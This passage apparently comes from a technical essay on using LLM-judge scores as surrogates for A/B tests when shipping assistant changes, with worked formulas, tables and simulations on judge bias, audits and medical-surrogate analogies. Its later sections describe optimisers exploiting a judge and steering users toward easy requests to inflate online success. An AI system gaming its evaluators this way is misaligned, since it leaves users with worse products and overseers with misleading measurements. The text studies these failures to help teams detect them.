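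Evidence from Meta is more favourable. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) had each candidate version of an assistant answer the same 4,832 cases. A classifier used each answer to estimate how likely the user was to return within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments converted differences in these estimates into predicted changes in engagement over seven days. They then froze the system and compared its predictions with later A/B tests.

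On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the system reached an F1 score of 81.1%. F1 combines the share of the system's definite predictions that the A/B tests confirmed with the share of clear A/B results that it predicted. The system never predicted a clear gain where the test found a clear loss, or the reverse. Without the conversion, the classifier's raw score got the direction wrong 31 times and reached an F1 of only 34.3%. The raw score had reached 75.8% on an earlier set of 286 comparisons, which included development data, so a team that had checked it only on that set could have trusted it far too much.

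The 113 comparisons are not independent, because several can share the same version of the assistant. The team also chose its analysis after it knew the results. Agreement was strongest when the two versions came from different capability tiers. It was more modest within a tier, where a team making small revisions most needs the agreement to be strong. Li, Nath and colleagues recommend using the system to choose which candidates to test, and still rely on A/B tests for launches.

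*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.668 (R² of about 0.45) between a language model's overall rating of a written product strategy proposal and the later A/B result. Noise in the A/B tests may have hidden a stronger relationship.

### A judge that favours one version

More data reduces random error in a score, but not an error that differs between the old and new versions. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and q₀ its specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share that the judge passes as

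p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose a new version is slightly worse, but its mistakes are harder to spot:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good outputs | 70% | 68% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Bad outputs that the judge passes | 10% | 30% |
| Good outputs passed, as a share of all outputs | 63.0% | 61.2% |
| Bad outputs passed, as a share of all outputs | 3.0% | 9.6% |
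| Measured quality | 66.0% | 70.8% |

True quality falls by 2 points, but measured quality rises by 4.8. In the support example, that rise would clear the 3.8-point threshold, so the team would ship the worse version without an A/B test. Even without tripling, a false-positive rate above 15% would have made measured quality rise.

If the judge had made errors at the same rates on both versions, the measured difference would only have shrunk. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, every difference is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so a fall of 2 points would appear as a fall of 1.6. A mediocre judge is therefore less of a problem for a team than one whose error rates depend on the version. Schultzberg gives an example in the other direction, in which a judge that is only 3 points less sensitive to the new version's style turns a real gain of 2 points into a measured loss of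 0.25.

Fleming and DeMets discuss the same problem in a medical trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. The trial used a positive biopsy as the surrogate. The drug shrinks the prostate and changes its texture, so false positives could be more common in one group than in the other.

Human labels can correct the measured share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity on a sample that people have labelled, then uses them to remove the bias. Solving the formula above for θ gives

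θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the new version this is (0.708 − 0.3)/0.6, or 68%, which is the correct value. But if the team labelled only outputs from the old version, it would use the old specificity and get (0.708 − 0.1)/0.8, or 76%, which is further from the correct value than the uncorrected 70.8%. People therefore need to label outputs from both versions.

The smaller the difference the team wants to detect, the more outputs it has to label. With about 60 bad outputs from each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 10% to 30%. To have the same chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87%, it would need roughly 1,800 good outputs from each. If it labels fewer, it can still calculate how uncertain the result is. In Schultzberg's example, if the judge's error rates might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect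 could be anywhere between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

### Why the rule hides its own failures

Once a team adopts the rule, it no longer A/B tests every change, only those with a middling effect on the score. If large gains in the score stop helping users, the team's A/B results won't show it, because the team ships those changes without testing them.

Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining data can rule this out. Any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0% to 100%, is compatible with exactly the same scores and the same A/B results in the middle range. Moya and colleagues' proof about training records has the same form.

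The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship anyway. The sample has to be random because results from only the suspicious-looking changes would not represent the rest. The tests need not delay a release, because the team can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

In a simulation with a 10% error limit, a team considered 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, changes that truly raised the score by more than 2 points stopped bringing larger gains for users, as might happen when developers begin to exploit a judge. Without audits, the team kept shipping about 19 changes per period, of which 31% were harmful or useless. Monitoring the A/B tests in the middle range for signs of trouble raised an alarm after this shift in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

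| | No audits | 40% of shipped changes audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the team detected the break | 1.7% | 96% |
| Harmful or useless changes shipped after the break, per run | 59 | 23 |

With audits, the median delay before detection was 3.5 periods. At 19 shipped changes per period, that delay covers about 27 audits. A single audit is weak evidence because its standard error of 0.3 points is nearly as large as the expected average gain from a shipped change, 0.38 points. Eight audits, roughly one period's worth, reduce the standard error of the average to about 0.13 points.

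At an audit rate of 40%, the team still has to run many of the A/B tests that the rule would have saved. At a lower rate, the team would still find the break eventually, but it would ship more bad changes first. Schultzberg does not say which rate is best. That depends on how much damage a bad change can do before anyone notices, so a team whose agent can delete files or move money may reasonably decide to A/B test every change.

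### When the agent was optimised on the score

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and optimising the score is an obvious way to break it. Suppose engineers made the past changes for reasons unrelated to the score, such as fixing a complaint, and the score rose when the product improved. If an optimiser then writes the next change to raise the score, the old relationship between score and outcome may no longer apply, as happened with the refund evaluator.

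Surrogates in medicine have the same limitation. Prentice defined a surrogate only relative to the treatments being compared, so blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Buyse and colleagues warn that evidence from older drugs may not apply to one that works by a new mechanism. An exploit is a new mechanism in this sense because it raises the score in a way that past changes did not.

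The rule remains valid for some uses of the score. Suppose a team writes ten prompt revisions in its usual way, scores them all and submits the best. The rule gives a probability of harm for each value of x, and this probability is the same whether or not the nine weaker candidates exist. But if the team keeps revising one prompt until it just clears the threshold, its shipped changes will cluster where the risk is close to 5%, instead of averaging 2.5%. And if it revises the prompt against the same tasks that produce x, the prompt can overfit those tasks, and the measurement error no longer averages zero. Using fresh tasks fixes the overfitting, but doesn't protect against an exploit that works on every task.

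A small number of exploits can be enough to break the limit. Take the support example with its threshold of +3.79, and suppose that 2% of candidate changes exploit the judge. Assume that 90% of these clear the threshold, against 7.1% of ordinary changes, and that their online effects have the usual average and spread but no connection to the score. Exploits then make up

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.071) ≈ 21%

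of the changes that the team ships. About 43% of exploits do not help users, against 2.5% of ordinary shipped changes, so the overall share of bad releases rises to about 11%, more than twice the limit. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general: a high threshold lets through few ordinary changes and most of the changes that someone made to pass it.

Developers should therefore treat changes from an optimiser as a separate class and run A/B tests on all of them until they have enough results to estimate how the surrogate relates to the real outcome for that class. A new optimiser, a new judge or a much longer training run may start another class. It also helps to keep a second score out of training and selection, as *SpecBench* did with its held-out tests. A good result on the score used in training is the weakest evidence, as Zhou and Tao's experiments with monitors showed.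 Where a team cannot collect enough results for a class, it can still use the score to decide which candidates deserve a full test, as Fleming and DeMets recommend for surrogates in early clinical trials.

The A/B test also has limits, because the online outcome is itself a surrogate for what developers want. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which users ask one of two models to draft an email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the old model's drafts are mostly generic and the new model's are mostly excellent. Users who get a generic draft make another routine request, while those who get an excellent one try something harder. The new model succeeds on 70% of hard requests and the old one on only 30%. But the new model receives 80 hard requests for every 10 that the old one receives, so its overall success rate is lower, at 81.1% against 86.7%. An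 A/B test on overall success rate would therefore favour the old model, even though it is no better on routine requests and much worse on hard ones.

An optimiser could use the same effect to raise the online outcome by steering users towards easy requests. Comparing both versions on the same requests would expose this. So would reporting which requests each version received and how often it succeeded on each kind, as Li recommends. Neither check would reveal harm that the online measure leaves out, such as a deleted file that the user has not yet missed.
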